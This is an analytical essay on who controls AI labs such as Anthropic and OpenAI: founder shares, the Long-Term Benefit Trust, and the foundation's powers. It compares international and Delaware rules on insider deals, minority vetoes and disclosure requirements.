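The last row shows how few people could end up in control. The special share lapses only after the number of the seven founders still in the founders' company has been below three for 90 days, so three members are enough to keep it. If a majority of the remaining members can decide how to vote the share, two people could direct 50.1% of the general vote while owning about 0.5% of the company. Those two could be Dario and Daniela Amodei, who are siblings. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes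 are split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes, so ordinary investors have the most influence when the founders disagree.

KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that after Anthropic's special share lapses, its directors will serve three-year terms in three groups, with one group up for election each year. This would slow a hostile buyer trying to replace the board, but also shareholders with a legitimate complaint.

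### How much power the trust has

According to Zinner, one of the trust's four board seats requires additional approval. If someone other than the trustees gives that approval, the trustees can freely choose only three directors, the same number as the founders. The fourth seat would go to someone acceptable to both sides or stay empty until they agreed.

Anthropic's trustees can serve any number of one-year terms. Before they appoint someone new, they have to notify the board's nominating and governance committee, which includes Daniela Amodei, the company's president. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors for this role, but it exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic qualifies because the trust controls its board. The trust's own power therefore allows an executive to sit on the committee. The notice gives management time to object to a new trustee, but not a veto.

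The trust had four trustees and one vacancy at the listing. The trustees were the head of a global health charity, a national security expert, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees who cannot judge a technical dispute themselves have to rely on someone else's account, and most people who know the details work for Anthropic.

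Critics have also questioned whether the trust could keep its powers in a serious dispute. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, on terms that Anthropic had not published. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* still called the trust opaque on October 22, 2026. Four days later, Rijo notes, the trust agreement and the founders' agreement became public as exhibits to the registration statement. Their publication answers the complaint about secrecy but not the one about stockholders' power.

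Before the listing, loops found nothing in the company's charter that would let other shareholders override the trust without its consent, and concluded that any such mechanism had to be in the trust agreement. On Mowshowitz's reading, employees could join the founders in overruling the trust. They would presumably do so through their Class E stock, which they lose if they go to work for a rival.

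This gives Anthropic's employees a formal version of the influence that OpenAI's staff had in 2023. Employees could restrain the founders by refusing to support them, but they also work for the founders, and many own shares in the company. If the trust's directors wanted to delay a profitable model for a year, the founders and employees would both have a financial reason to overrule them. However, many employees may have joined because of the mission and might defend it against trustees who had lost interest in it.

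### The charities' votes and the Public Benefit Fund

*Dario Amodei’s 80% pledge is ‘voluntary, revocable’, Anthropic says* (Dina, 2026) reports that the chief executive's two irrevocable proxies cover shares that other people give to the charities. He therefore gains votes when an employee donates shares to them, whereas a sale on the stock market would spread those votes among many buyers.

If all seven founders gave 80% of their shares to the two funds, Amodei could vote about 7% of the company's stock in addition to what he kept. Those votes would make little difference while the founders stayed united, because the special share already gives them a majority, but they could matter a great deal once that share lapsed.

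There is a reasonable case for the proxies, since owners might donate less if their votes went to charities that didn't follow the company closely. However, the proxies are irrevocable, while the founders can revoke their pledges to donate. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) quotes filing language that describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

The Public Benefit Fund is separate from the founders' pledges. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares into it, about 5% of the company, worth some $74 billion on November 23, 2026. The board may add another 2% of the company for every 50% its value rises above a baseline. The fund's shares are Class N, so they don't currently add to anyone's general votes.

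But Anthropic wholly owns the fund. Unless the fund's rules let outsiders decide how the money is spent, whoever controls Anthropic will also control a very large charitable budget. Anthropic has said it will disclose more about the fund's governance in the coming months.

Insiders could use such a budget to gain influence without becoming richer. A charity hoping for a large grant may hesitate to criticize the company or ask a regulator to investigate it. Obsolete predicted in May 2025 that OpenAI's nonprofit would direct money toward groups that could make life difficult for the company, such as California nonprofits. When the recapitalization closed, Obsolete considered it too early to tell whether the prediction was right. Grants to potential critics can also be sincere, since a charity that knows enough to criticize an AI lab may be a good recipient for money meant to address AI's effects.

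The fund's shares could also gain votes later, because Class N stock generally becomes Class A when it passes to an unaffiliated third party. If a charity received shares from the fund and signed a proxy like the existing two, Amodei would control the new votes. Anthropic could prevent this by requiring charities to vote those shares themselves or leave them unvoted.

### Who could change the mission

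Under Delaware's default rules, a company can change its charter if the board proposes an amendment and stockholders holding a majority of the votes approve it.

At Anthropic, the founders could supply the stockholder approval on their own. They would also need the votes of four of the seven directors, or more if the charter requires it. If the three directors elected by the general vote supported them, the founders would have to persuade only one of the trust's four. The trustees could replace a director who was about to side with the founders, but only if they learned of the plan in time.

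At OpenAI, the foundation's 26% stake would not be enough to defeat an amendment that the other stockholders wanted. The foundation's protection comes mainly from its power over the directors, who have to propose any amendment. It therefore depends on whether the directors who sit on both the foundation's and the company's boards are willing to defend the mission.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
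|---|---|---|
| Who could propose a new mission? | The company's board, which the foundation appoints | The company's board, most of which the trust elects |
| Who would have to agree? | A majority of stockholders and, in practice, the foundation's directors | The founders and at least one of the trust's directors |
| Who would know in advance? | The attorneys general, if the change restricted the foundation's governance rights | The trustees, if a director or employee told them |

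OpenAI must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it restricts the foundation's governance rights, which is a useful protection against a sudden change in the rules. The requirement would probably not apply if the foundation gradually replaced its directors with people who cared less about the mission, because its formal rights would stay the same. Members of the foundation's board must also meet with the attorneys general's offices twice a year to report on progress toward the mission, and senior people at the company must do so every quarter. Those meetings might reveal a gradual change if officials asked the right questions and got candid answers.

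If the trust's stock ended up with someone not bound by Anthropic's mission, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, according to KSL. The wording of the mission would stay the same, but the new holder could choose directors with a very different idea of what it required.

Outsiders' best regular source of information may be the annual report on Anthropic's own progress (Anthropic, 2026), which ends with a commentary from the trust. Anthropic describes the trustees as an independent body that works to hold the company to its mission. A commentary that recorded a disagreement and what the company did about it would be better evidence of this than one that expressed general approval.

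### Protection from investors or a missing check

In its filing, Anthropic defends the special share by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), which republishes a Reuters story, mentions this aim but adds that the share insulates the company's leaders from market forces, which can be true even if the founders are good stewards.

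Investors could weaken the mission without meaning any harm. A pension fund that bought shares at $83 has good reason to complain when Anthropic delays a product. Without the special share, such investors would have much more say over three board seats, shareholder proposals and any merger that needed their approval.

Founder control is also common, and it has not generally been bad for shareholders. Lichtenberg cites figures from finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of US IPOs in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with such structures have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. But founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand control, so founder control may not have caused the higher returns. Shareholder returns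 are also weak evidence of whether a company kept to a public mission.

The trust already prevents outside investors from electing most of Anthropic's board, so protection from investors is not quite enough to justify the founders' share. A better argument is that the share protects the trust. If a supermajority of stockholders can still change the trust's powers, as in the 2023 design, and the founders' share counts toward that vote, investors can no longer weaken the trust unless the founders agree.

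The objection is that this leaves the trust dependent on the people it most needs to restrain. Outside investors may guard a public mission poorly, but they object when a chief executive overpays a friend's company or refuses to leave after a serious failure. At Anthropic they can complain, sell their shares or go to court, but they cannot outvote the founders. As the diversion model implies, the founders also have less to lose from a bad deal because their share of the profits is small and shrinking.

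A veto over changes to the trust would have been enough to keep investors from dismantling it. The power to overrule the trust with the employees' help goes further and needs a different justification. One possible justification is that it protects against trustees who prove incompetent or give in to outside pressure. Trustees who choose their own successors need some outside check, but the founders and their employees are a doubtful choice because they would often be a party to the dispute.

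## Approval by people with no stake in the deal

The most common protection against a self-serving deal is to have someone other than the insider decide. Companies usually give the decision to disinterested directors or shareholders, who may ask an outside expert whether the price is fair. At a mission-bound lab, though, people with no stake in a particular contract may still gain financially at the mission's expense.

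### One deal under 72 legal systems

*The Law and Economics of Self-Dealing* (Djankov, La Porta and colleagues, 2008) compared national rules by asking lawyers in many countries about the same imaginary deal. In it, James owns 60% of Buyer, a listed company, and 90% of Seller, a hardware chain that has closed many of its stores and has trucks it no longer uses. He proposes that Buyer purchase the trucks for cash equal to 10% of Buyer's assets. James sits on Buyer's five-member board and has appointed two directors to it, and his son is Buyer's chief executive. For every $100 that Buyer overpays, James loses $60 through his stake in Buyer and gains $90 through his stake in Seller.

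The lawyers described the minimum their countries' laws required in May 2003. The researchers turned the answers from 72 countries into an anti-self-dealing index that runs from 0 to 1. Half of each country's score depends on whether disinterested shareholders must approve the deal and how much James and Buyer must disclose beforehand. The other half depends on what minority shareholders can do afterwards, including how easily they could prove wrongdoing in court.

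Italy, which ranked 35th on the index, left the decision to Buyer's disinterested directors. Djankov and colleagues doubted that this would stop James, because those directors owed him their seats and courts rarely held directors liable for a deal with a plausible business purpose. The United Kingdom, which ranked third, required a shareholder vote in which James could not take part, after an independent adviser had reviewed the terms. The United States relied on lawsuits. Under Delaware law, Buyer's board could approve the purchase without asking shareholders, and James could join in the decision, but the directors might then have to prove in court that the deal was fair.

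Countries with higher scores had larger stock markets and more initial public offerings, and buyers there paid less for control. A two-standard-deviation increase in the "before the deal" half of the index, a large difference between countries, was associated with a drop of 9 percentage points in the typical control premium. The average premium was only 11%. A rule requiring disinterested shareholders to approve the deal by itself predicted larger stock markets and lower premiums. Heavier fines and prison terms did not predict larger markets, though the researchers had no data on how often countries imposed them.

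These results are weak evidence that approval rules prevent tunneling. Countries that require a vote also tend to require more disclosure and to have different courts, newspapers and tax systems. A large stock market could also lead to stricter rules, by creating many investors who lobby for them. The researchers tried to address this by using common-law heritage, which long predates modern stock markets, to predict a country's score. But they acknowledged that legal heritage also shapes a country's other laws, any of which could affect its stock market.

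Rules on paper may also differ from what companies do. The World Bank adopted a similar index for its *Doing Business* reports, and in 2018 it ranked Singapore first, Hong Kong and Malaysia joint third, and India 20th. *Related Party Transactions in Commonwealth Asia* questions whether those scores reflect how well the countries control insiders in practice. Studies of legal reforms are more useful because they can compare companies covered by a new rule with similar companies that were not.

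### Independent directors in Korea

After the Asian financial crisis, Korea passed a law in 1999 that required companies with more than 2 trillion won in assets (about $2 billion) to fill at least half of their board seats with outside directors. These companies also needed an audit committee made up mostly of outside directors and a committee to nominate outside directors. Smaller listed companies had to fill only a quarter of their seats with outside directors.

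*The effect of board structure on firm value* (Black and Kim, 2011) compared companies on either side of this threshold. Share prices at large companies rose by about 15% relative to those at medium-sized companies around the main announcements. Six similar East Asian countries did not show the same pattern, so a regional recovery that favored large companies is an unlikely explanation. Smaller companies that voluntarily adopted the main reforms had similar gains.

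A higher share price could mean that companies became better run or that insiders took less from them. To separate these explanations, *Why Does Corporate Governance Affect Firm Value* (Black, Jang and colleagues, 2015) identified companies that traded with affiliates in which the controlling family had a larger financial stake. Those families had a reason to set prices that favored the affiliates. The large companies in this group gained roughly 30% during the reform, compared with 5% to 10% for large companies whose families had no such motive.

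The companies did not trade less with their affiliates after the reform, but these trades seemed to do less damage to the value of better-governed companies, which suggests that prices became fairer. The researchers could not see the prices themselves, and part of their evidence uses the profit-tracing method whose use in India Siegel and Choudhury criticized. The share price results do not depend on that method, but they show what investors expected from the reform, which may be more than it delivered.

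Korea's large companies opposed the law, as we would expect if the people who controlled them stood to lose from it. The result may not apply to AI labs, however. Korean boards had almost no outside directors before 1998, so the first few may have had an unusually large effect. OpenAI and Anthropic already have outside directors, so adding another may have little effect.

### How Satyam's board approved the Maytas deal

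Satyam, an Indian technology company, had respected independent directors on its board, including a Harvard professor and the former dean of a leading business school. On December 16, 2008, the board considered buying two companies linked to the family of the chairman, Ramalinga Raju, for about 77 billion rupees ($1.6 billion). The companies, Maytas Infra and Maytas Properties, built infrastructure and owned land. Compliance Week estimated that Raju and his family could have gained up to $570 million from the deal.

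Raju stepped aside while the board discussed the purchase. According to the minutes described in Business Standard's *Satyam directors asked questions, but only just*, one director warned against using the directors as a "rubber stamp", and others asked about the risks and the valuation. The chief financial officer told them that the accounting firm Ernst & Young had valued Maytas Properties at about 65 billion rupees, and that a confidentiality agreement prevented Satyam from naming the valuer publicly. Nobody challenged this or asked how the valuer had reached the figure, and the directors approved the deal unanimously. Ernst & Young later denied having done the valuation.

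Satyam did not ask shareholders to vote on the purchase. But it had to announce the deal, and investors responded by selling. NDTV's *Satyam Fraud* reports that the company's US-listed shares fell by nearly 55% overnight. Raju canceled the purchase the next day.

Three weeks later he confessed to years of accounting fraud. Satyam had reported 53.6 billion rupees in cash, but 50.4 billion of it did not exist, so the directors had approved spending money that the company did not have. According to the confession, which SEBI's *Order in the matter of Satyam Computer Services Ltd* (2015) reproduces, the Maytas deal was a last attempt to replace fictitious assets with real ones.

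One of them, T. R. Prasad, defended the board in Business Standard, saying it would have scrutinized the deal rigorously before completing it. The minutes give this some support, since the directors asked for a full justification if the price turned out to be well above the value of the assets. But they approved the deal without waiting for the answer, and so gave up most of their bargaining power.

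Raju's absence from the discussion mattered little because his staff still supplied the information. The same problem could weaken recusal at OpenAI. The directors would have learned much more from one call to Ernst & Young. A board committee is far harder to mislead if it chooses its own valuer and speaks to that person without management present.

Satyam's investors did not know about the fraud, but they stopped the deal because the conflict of interest was obvious and the deal would have used up nearly all the cash the company claimed to have. Investors might not notice a deal as small relative to the company as the Helion proposal was to OpenAI.

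### Israel's minority veto over pay

A minority veto requires a deal to win a majority of the votes of shareholders who have no stake in it. Companies sometimes offer one voluntarily, but insiders tend to do so when the deal is likely to pass. Israel provides better evidence of the veto's effects because its government imposed the veto on existing arrangements.

Before 2011, pay for a controlling shareholder or their relatives needed the support of only a third of minority shareholders, and that approval lasted indefinitely. The reform required support from a majority of them and a new vote every three years. Other executives' pay did not need minority approval, so those executives were a natural comparison group.

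*The Effect of Minority Veto Rights on Controller Pay Tunneling* (Fried, Kamar and Yafeh, 2019) followed about 4,900 executives at 554 companies from 2008 to 2015. After a reform gave minority shareholders a veto over the pay of controllers and their relatives, those executives earned 13% to 17% less than they would have if their pay had kept pace with other executives' pay. The effect was about 20% where the first deadline fell in 2011, which left the least time to prepare. Total pay fell in 280 of the 773 cases the minority approved, about twice the rate for other kinds of approval.

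Rami Levy, a supermarket owner, had to halve his bonus to win the vote. Other controllers gave up their salaries or resigned. The share of controllers and their relatives who dropped off their company's list of top earners each year rose from 6% to between 9% and 12%, with no increase among other executives. Of the roughly 300 who dropped off, about 50 kept their jobs for little or no pay, and people unconnected to the controller replaced about 30.

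Insiders who lose one source of income may look for another, as researchers suspected had happened in Bulgaria after its reform of share issues. Fried and colleagues found no sign of this in Israel, where other related-party transactions at 108 companies with data fell by about half relative to company assets. These deals needed the same minority approval unless they were part of ordinary business, so controllers could not easily use them instead. Fried and colleagues warned that the lower volume of deals does not show how much value insiders had been taking through them.

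The reform did not detectably raise the value of companies where controllers took pay cuts. This is not surprising, since a 13% to 17% cut in the average controller's pay is only about $50,000 to $70,000 a year. The study is good evidence that a veto can change what insiders receive, but it provides little evidence about how a veto would affect much larger deals.

The expiry date on approvals may have mattered as much as the veto. When approvals never expired, a controller with a generous contract did not have to seek approval again. A similar rule could work for executive pay or consulting contracts at a lab. It would be less effective for computing contracts like Anthropic's, because a vote to withdraw approval in year three would not release the company from minimum payments that run for a decade.

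### India's minority veto over insider deals

The Satyam scandal helped persuade India to require shareholder votes on large related-party transactions and to bar connected shareholders from voting. Li (2021), in *Do Majority-of-Minority Shareholder Voting Rights Reduce Expropriation?*, compared companies that the rule was likely to affect with others. The volume of related-party transactions fell at the affected companies relative to the rest, and share prices rose on news that the rule was likely to pass.

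Li's summary of the research, *Majority-of-Minority Shareholder Voting Rights Can Reduce Expropriation* (2022), gives figures for 348 of the first votes. More than a quarter of the eligible votes went against nearly 10% of the proposals, compared with 0.6% of other proposals at the same companies. India at first required three-quarters of the votes for approval, so this much opposition could defeat a deal. *Disclosure and Shareholder Voting* (He, Jain and Sunder, 2020) cites an earlier draft of Li's study in which 7.8% of proposals failed.

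Most of the effect probably came from deals that insiders never proposed. Li found that insider deals at affected companies became more closely associated with high profits after the rule took effect, which suggests that the rule mainly deterred bad deals. It may also have deterred some good ones, since a manager might avoid a useful but complicated deal that shareholders could misunderstand.

Shareholders still depend on the company for most of what they know about a proposal. In a study by He and colleagues, the tone of a company's description of a deal was linked to how much support the deal won from institutional investors. If the insider's staff write the only account of the deal, a shareholder veto can therefore fail for the same reason Satyam's board did.

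Excluding insiders from the vote is essential. *Shareholder Voting and Outcomes for the NIFTY-500 Companies 2025* (2026), a review by IiAS, an Indian firm that advises investors on voting, found that even high dissent rarely changed the results on director appointments and executive pay. The firm attributed this to low turnout among small shareholders. But controlling shareholders can usually vote on such matters, so the other shareholders may have little chance of winning even if more of them voted.

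Minority vetoes also have drawbacks. Jin and Wu studied a Chinese rule that required minority approval for certain management proposals. Companies under the rule became slower to invest in profitable opportunities, and their shares lost value. They attribute this to greater difficulty in raising money, and note that minority shareholders can lack the information they need to decide well. An AI lab that had to wait two months for a vote on every computing contract could lose scarce chips to a competitor.

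A size threshold reduces this burden, but the usual thresholds would exempt important deals at a large lab. According to He and colleagues, India's rule covered transactions worth more than 10% of a company's revenue. For OpenAI, which had $13 billion in revenue in 2025, that threshold would be $1.3 billion, so the proposed $500 million investment in Helion would not have needed a vote. A fixed dollar limit would better catch deals that are small for the lab but very large for one of its leaders.

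### Outside experts and the British reform

Outside experts can judge a price without running the company or owning its shares, but they rarely have the power to reject a deal. The usefulness of their opinion therefore depends on the directors or shareholders who receive it. There is also less evidence about their effect, because the anti-self-dealing index combines independent reviews with disclosure, and the reforms in Israel, India and Korea mainly concerned votes and boards.

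Expert valuations are most useful when a market exists for what the company is buying. For shares in a company like Helion, an honest expert might have to give a range so wide that almost any price would fall inside it. An insider can also look for an expert likely to give a favorable valuation, and an expert who wants more work has a reason to give one. Letting disinterested directors choose and pay the expert reduces these problems.

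An opinion that a price is fair also does not establish that the company should make the purchase. Someone could correctly certify that the price of James's trucks was fair even though Buyer did not need them.

In July 2024, the United Kingdom's Financial Conduct Authority stopped requiring shareholder votes on most large related-party transactions by listed companies. For deals above a 5% size threshold, the company must instead get approval from directors without a conflict, obtain an adviser's opinion that the terms are fair and reasonable, and announce the details. Company law still requires shareholders to approve large purchases of assets from a director, but it does not stop the director from voting as a shareholder.

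The regulator wanted to attract companies to London, after the number listed in the UK had fallen by about 40% since 2008. Votes took time and required expensive documents, which could disadvantage a British company against a bidder that could sign immediately. Shareholders rarely rejected a deal, so supporters of the change thought the votes added little. Investors could still question directors, sell their shares or vote against the board later.

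A veto that works well will produce few rejections, because insiders will not propose deals they expect to lose. The rarity of rejections is therefore weaker evidence against vetoes than it seems. In India, the fall in the volume of deals was as important as the failed votes. Investors have less power when a company announces a deal after signing it than when they vote beforehand, unless they can react as strongly as Satyam's investors did.

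The reform would lower the UK's score on the anti-self-dealing index by at least 0.25, close to the 0.31 gap between the average common-law and civil-law countries. It is too early to tell whether tunneling will increase. If it does not increase over the next several years, that would be good evidence that disclosure and expert opinions can replace a vote, at least in a country with active investors and a strong financial press.

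### What Delaware law requires

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law governs their deals with insiders. Its strictest test, entire fairness, requires the insiders to prove that both the process and the price were fair. Judges look at who started the deal and when, how the two sides negotiated, and what the directors knew. For many years, if either an independent committee or the minority shareholders approved a deal with a controlling shareholder, the court still examined its fairness, but the shareholders who sued had to prove that it was unfair.

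In 2014 the Delaware Supreme Court offered controllers a way to avoid this examination. Ronald Perelman's holding company owned 43% of M&F Worldwide and wanted to buy the rest. It promised at the start to go ahead only if both an independent committee and a majority of the other shareholders approved. The court held that judges should defer to a decision made this way. Lawyers call the process MFW approval, after the company. The promise had to come before any bargaining over price, because otherwise a controller could offer the committee a shareholder vote instead of a higher price.

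In 2024 the court confirmed that controllers needed both approvals to get this protection for any deal that gave them a special benefit, including ordinary contracts. Around this time, Tesla and some other companies moved their legal homes out of Delaware, partly because of rulings against their controllers. Delaware's legislature responded in March 2025 by passing amendments called SB 21.

| Type of deal | Approval that protected it before SB 21 | Approval that protects it now |
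|---|---|---|
| A controlling shareholder buys out the other owners | Committee and minority vote | Committee and minority vote |
| Any other deal with a controlling shareholder | Committee and minority vote | Committee or minority vote |
| A deal with a director or officer who is not a controller | Disinterested directors or shareholders | Disinterested directors or shareholders, with clearer rules |

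A company can skip these approvals and defend the deal as fair. But if disinterested people who know the important facts approve the deal, insiders don't have to pay damages merely because the price was unfair.

The amendments also made the vote easier to win. Under MFW, a deal needed a majority of all the minority's shares, but now it needs only a majority of the votes cast. If the minority owns 100 million shares and votes 60 million of them, the deal now passes with just over 30 million in favor, instead of just over 50 million.

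Shareholders of the energy company Clearway challenged SB 21, arguing that the legislature had unconstitutionally taken power from Delaware's business court. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected the argument in February 2026, but did not rule on whether one approval protects shareholders as well as two.

The evidence from other countries gives some reason to prefer two approvals, one from a committee of independent directors and one from shareholders with no stake in the deal. Fried and colleagues consider independent directors insufficient alone because controllers typically appoint them, and Satyam's directors failed even though the founding family owned less than 9% of the company. But a committee can bargain over the price or demand confidential documents, which scattered shareholders cannot do. The two approvals work best together because the committee can negotiate knowing that shareholders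 may refuse a poor deal.

### How these rules fit the labs

Delaware's categories fit the labs' conflicts poorly. Altman owns no OpenAI stock, so a deal with Helion would fall under the rules for directors and officers. Approval by informed, disinterested directors would be enough, without a shareholder vote, even though a leader without equity has the strongest motive to let the lab overpay.

SB 21 also says that someone who lacks the power to elect most of the board can be a controlling shareholder only with at least a third of the votes. Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI after the recapitalization was below that threshold, and Amazon and Google own even less of Anthropic. Delaware law does not treat these suppliers as controllers, even though their computing contracts are worth far more than any known deal between a lab and a company its leader owns. Unless a director has a conflict, the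 board can approve such contracts like any other purchase.

The OpenAI Foundation counts as a controlling shareholder because it appoints the company's directors. If the foundation asked the company for extra shares or a large donation, Microsoft, employees and other investors would be entitled to a minority vote to protect them from the foundation. In the standard case the controller is the danger, but here the controller is the charity that is supposed to defend the mission.

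At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust is in a similar position because it elects four of the seven directors. It is less clear whether the founders' company qualifies, since its 50.1% of the general vote elects only three. If Anthropic bought something from a founder and chose to hold a minority vote, the founders' votes would not count, so their special share would give them no advantage. Anthropic's charter could require such a vote for every large deal with a founder, whether or not the founders count as controllers under Delaware law.

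The law also makes it hard to challenge the independence of directors at listed companies. Once the board has decided that a director is independent under stock exchange rules, courts must presume that the director is disinterested in a deal they are not a party to, unless a shareholder has strong and specific evidence to the contrary. This already applies to Anthropic and would apply to OpenAI after an IPO. The presumption could matter a great deal at OpenAI, because three of its directors ran businesses with commercial ties to the company when its board decided that they were independent.

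### When disinterested shareholders want the mission to lose

Under Delaware law, a benefit that all shareholders receive does not make any of them "interested". Suppose OpenAI could add $20 billion to its value by releasing a model before finishing its safety tests, and the expected harm to the public is $50 billion. Every investor would count as disinterested despite having a financial reason to vote for the release. Even the foundation, with a 26% stake, would gain $5.2 billion.

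A minority veto therefore protects the mission only when the mission and the investors lose together.

| Decision | Who would lose | Would a minority veto help? |
|---|---|---|
| Overpaying a company that a leader owns | All shareholders, including OpenAI's foundation | Yes |
| Overpaying an investor for computing power | The other shareholders | Yes, if the supplier cannot vote |
| Replacing the foundation's claim with a smaller one | The foundation | No, because other shareholders would gain |
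| Weakening a safety committee to release models sooner | The public | Probably not |

Some investors might still vote for the mission. An index fund owns part of nearly every large company, so it would lose money if an AI accident damaged the whole economy. But the fund's managers may think such an accident is unlikely, and they have to explain each quarter's returns long before anyone knows whether they were right.

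### Who could hold a veto for the mission

None of the reforms in Israel, India or Korea gave a veto to someone acting for the public. The closest evidence comes from American hospitals, where strict state oversight prevented some helpful takeovers as well as harmful ones. A veto to protect an AI lab's mission would therefore be partly an experiment, and who holds it matters more than the exact voting rule.

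At OpenAI, the foundation's directors are the natural people to approve such deals because they have a legal duty to the mission, but in October 2025 all but one of them also sat on the company's board. A rule excluding directors who sat on both boards would have left the decision to one person. The foundation could solve this by adding several directors who have no role at the company and letting only them approve changes that affect the foundation's stake or the company's safety rules. Federal tax law already encourages charities to rely on disinterested directors when dealing with their own insiders, but this might not cover a purchase by the company.

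Besides being independent, these directors would need access to the company's safety staff and enough money to hire their own lawyers and valuers.

Anthropic's trustees are better placed in one respect, because they have no financial stake in the company and do not run it. They can already replace directors, but that is a drastic response to one bad contract. Giving them a veto over large deals with founders would be a fairly small change, though it would offer little protection if founders and employees could overrule it.

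Employees know the most about whether a decision would harm the mission, but their shares and jobs give them a stake in it, which makes them poor candidates for a formal veto. They could instead have the right to send written objections directly to whoever holds the veto. Such a protected channel might have helped the OpenAI employees who reportedly avoided writing about the Helion proposal.

State attorneys general have no financial stake and can act for the public, but they cannot review a lab's contracts every week. They are better suited to rare decisions, such as a change in the foundation's rights, than to deals in which the lab could lose its computing power if approval is delayed.

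A mission veto should probably cover a short list of decisions, including changes to the charter, to the foundation's or trust's powers, and to the authority of safety committees. The veto holders could also review deals with leaders' companies that exceed a fixed dollar amount. A broad veto would slow the lab down and tempt its holders to demand concessions on unrelated matters. Setting a deadline for each decision and requiring written reasons for any refusal would limit both problems.

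Even a well-designed veto can only block a proposal. A lab can neglect its mission by leaving safety jobs unfilled or giving a safety team too little computing power, and shareholders, directors and trustees would have nothing to veto. To notice this neglect, the people guarding the mission would need regular information about what the lab is doing.

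## Disclosure rules and audits

American law gives outsiders some of this information, though most of it is about money. Listed companies and charities must disclose certain deals with their insiders, and an outside auditor checks what listed companies report. Jorgensen and Morley (2017), in *Discussion of “Are Related Party Transactions Red Flags?”*, note that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) relies solely on disclosure to regulate these deals, whereas Canadian regulators also require minority votes and independent valuations for some of them. The American rules therefore help only if someone reads the information and can act on it.

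### What listed companies must reveal

The main rule for listed companies is Item 404 of the SEC's Regulation S-K (eCFR, *Transactions with related persons, promoters and certain control persons*). A company must describe any deal worth more than $120,000 in which a "related person" has a material interest. Related persons include directors, executive officers, large holders of voting stock and their immediate families, stepchildren and in-laws included. The company must name the person, explain their connection to the deal, and give the approximate value of the deal and of the person's interest in it. It must also describe its policy for approving such deals and identify any that did not follow the policy.

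Item 404's disclosure threshold is very low for an AI lab. At a company with OpenAI's 2025 revenue, India's rule on shareholder votes would have started at $1.3 billion, more than 10,000 times higher. But India's rule gave shareholders a veto, while Item 404 only requires companies to tell them what happened.

The exemptions matter more than the threshold. A company need not report a deal if the insider's only connection to the other side is a seat on its board, a stake of less than 10% (counting shares owned by all the company's other related persons), or both. Deals with prices set by competitive bidding are also exempt, as are benefits that all holders of a class of stock receive in proportion to their holdings. If a lab weakened its safety rules and all its shareholders became richer, this would not count as an insider deal under Item 404.

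A large investor counts as a related person under Item 404 only if it owns more than 5% of a class of voting stock. Amazon and Google each owned well over 5% of Anthropic after the listing, but if they held only nonvoting Class N shares, Item 404 would not cover their deals with the company. Anthropic published its main contracts with them anyway, because a separate rule requires companies to file important contracts.

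Accounting rules also require companies to disclose material deals with related parties in a note to their financial statements, including the nature of the relationship and the amounts. Companies can often combine similar deals in this note, so a reader may see one total for a dozen contracts.

### What charities must reveal

Most large American charities file a public tax return called Form 990. They use its Schedule L to report loans, grants and business deals involving insiders, their relatives, and companies in which these people together own more than 35%. Altman's stake in Helion, roughly a third, is just under that threshold, but other insiders' shares could push the total over it.

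Since 2008, charities have also had to state whether they became aware of a significant "asset diversion" during the year, meaning an unauthorized use of their assets, such as theft. A diversion is significant if it exceeds $250,000, 5% of the charity's total assets or 5% of its gross receipts. The OpenAI Foundation would therefore have to disclose a $300,000 theft by an employee, even though it valued its interest in OpenAI at $167 billion.

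The question would not cover a terrible deal if the board had authorized it. It is therefore much more useful for detecting embezzlement than for detecting self-serving deals that insiders get approved through the proper channels.

Nonprofits' filings are often incomplete and inaccurate, according to research by Michelle Yetman, an accounting professor, described in Poets&Quants' *Thought Leadership At UC-Davis Graduate School Of Management*. The tax authorities have little incentive to audit organizations that owe no tax.

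### One deal under each set of rules

Suppose a lab agrees to pay a cooling equipment company $50 million a year for five years. The lab's chief executive owns 30% of this company and none of the lab. Similar equipment would cost $40 million a year elsewhere, so the lab overpays by $50 million in total, and the chief executive's share of that is $15 million.

A listed lab would report the deal at $250 million, since Item 404 requires the lab to count every payment due under the contract. It would probably put the chief executive's interest at $75 million, or 30% of the total, because that figure is calculated without regard to profit or loss. The $15 million would not appear in the disclosure. The lab would report the same numbers if $250 million were a fair price.

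| Who signs the contract | What outsiders learn | When they learn it |
|---|---|---|
| A private lab | Nothing from a public filing, though investors may see a note in the accounts | Perhaps never, unless the lab goes public or someone leaks the contract |
| A listed lab | The chief executive's name and stake, the total price, and whether the lab followed its approval policy | Usually within about a year |
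| A nonprofit parent | Probably nothing on Schedule L, because 30% is below the 35% line | Up to 22 months later, if a larger stake makes the deal reportable |
| A company that a nonprofit controls | Nothing on the parent's Schedule L, which covers the charity's own deals | Depends on whether the company is private or listed |

The chief executive would still gain $4.5 million with a 9% stake in the supplier instead of 30%. Even a listed lab could then leave the deal out of its disclosures if no other related person owned shares in the supplier.

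OpenAI is a private company controlled by a charity, so neither Item 404 nor Schedule L currently covers its purchases. If it registered to sell shares in an IPO, it would have to report insider deals from its last complete fiscal year and the two years before that. If that last complete year were 2026, the disclosures in its public filing would go back to January 2024 and include any reportable agreement with Helion from that year. Disclosure of deals with Stripe, Cerebras and Reddit would depend on whether Altman and OpenAI's other related persons together owned at least 10% of each company.

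Item 404 probably wouldn't require OpenAI to tell investors about the $500 million investment in Helion that Altman reportedly proposed. The rule covers proposals only while they are current, so it would not cover one that OpenAI had already dropped.

### The terms missing from Anthropic's contracts

A public contract may omit the numbers outsiders most need. Rijo found that Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it filed with its registration statement. SEC rules allow this for information that a company treats as private or confidential and that is not material, roughly meaning it would not matter to a reasonable investor. Anthropic withheld the price of each pod of chips, the revenue targets that unlock Google's funding and the units of capacity that unlock Amazon's.

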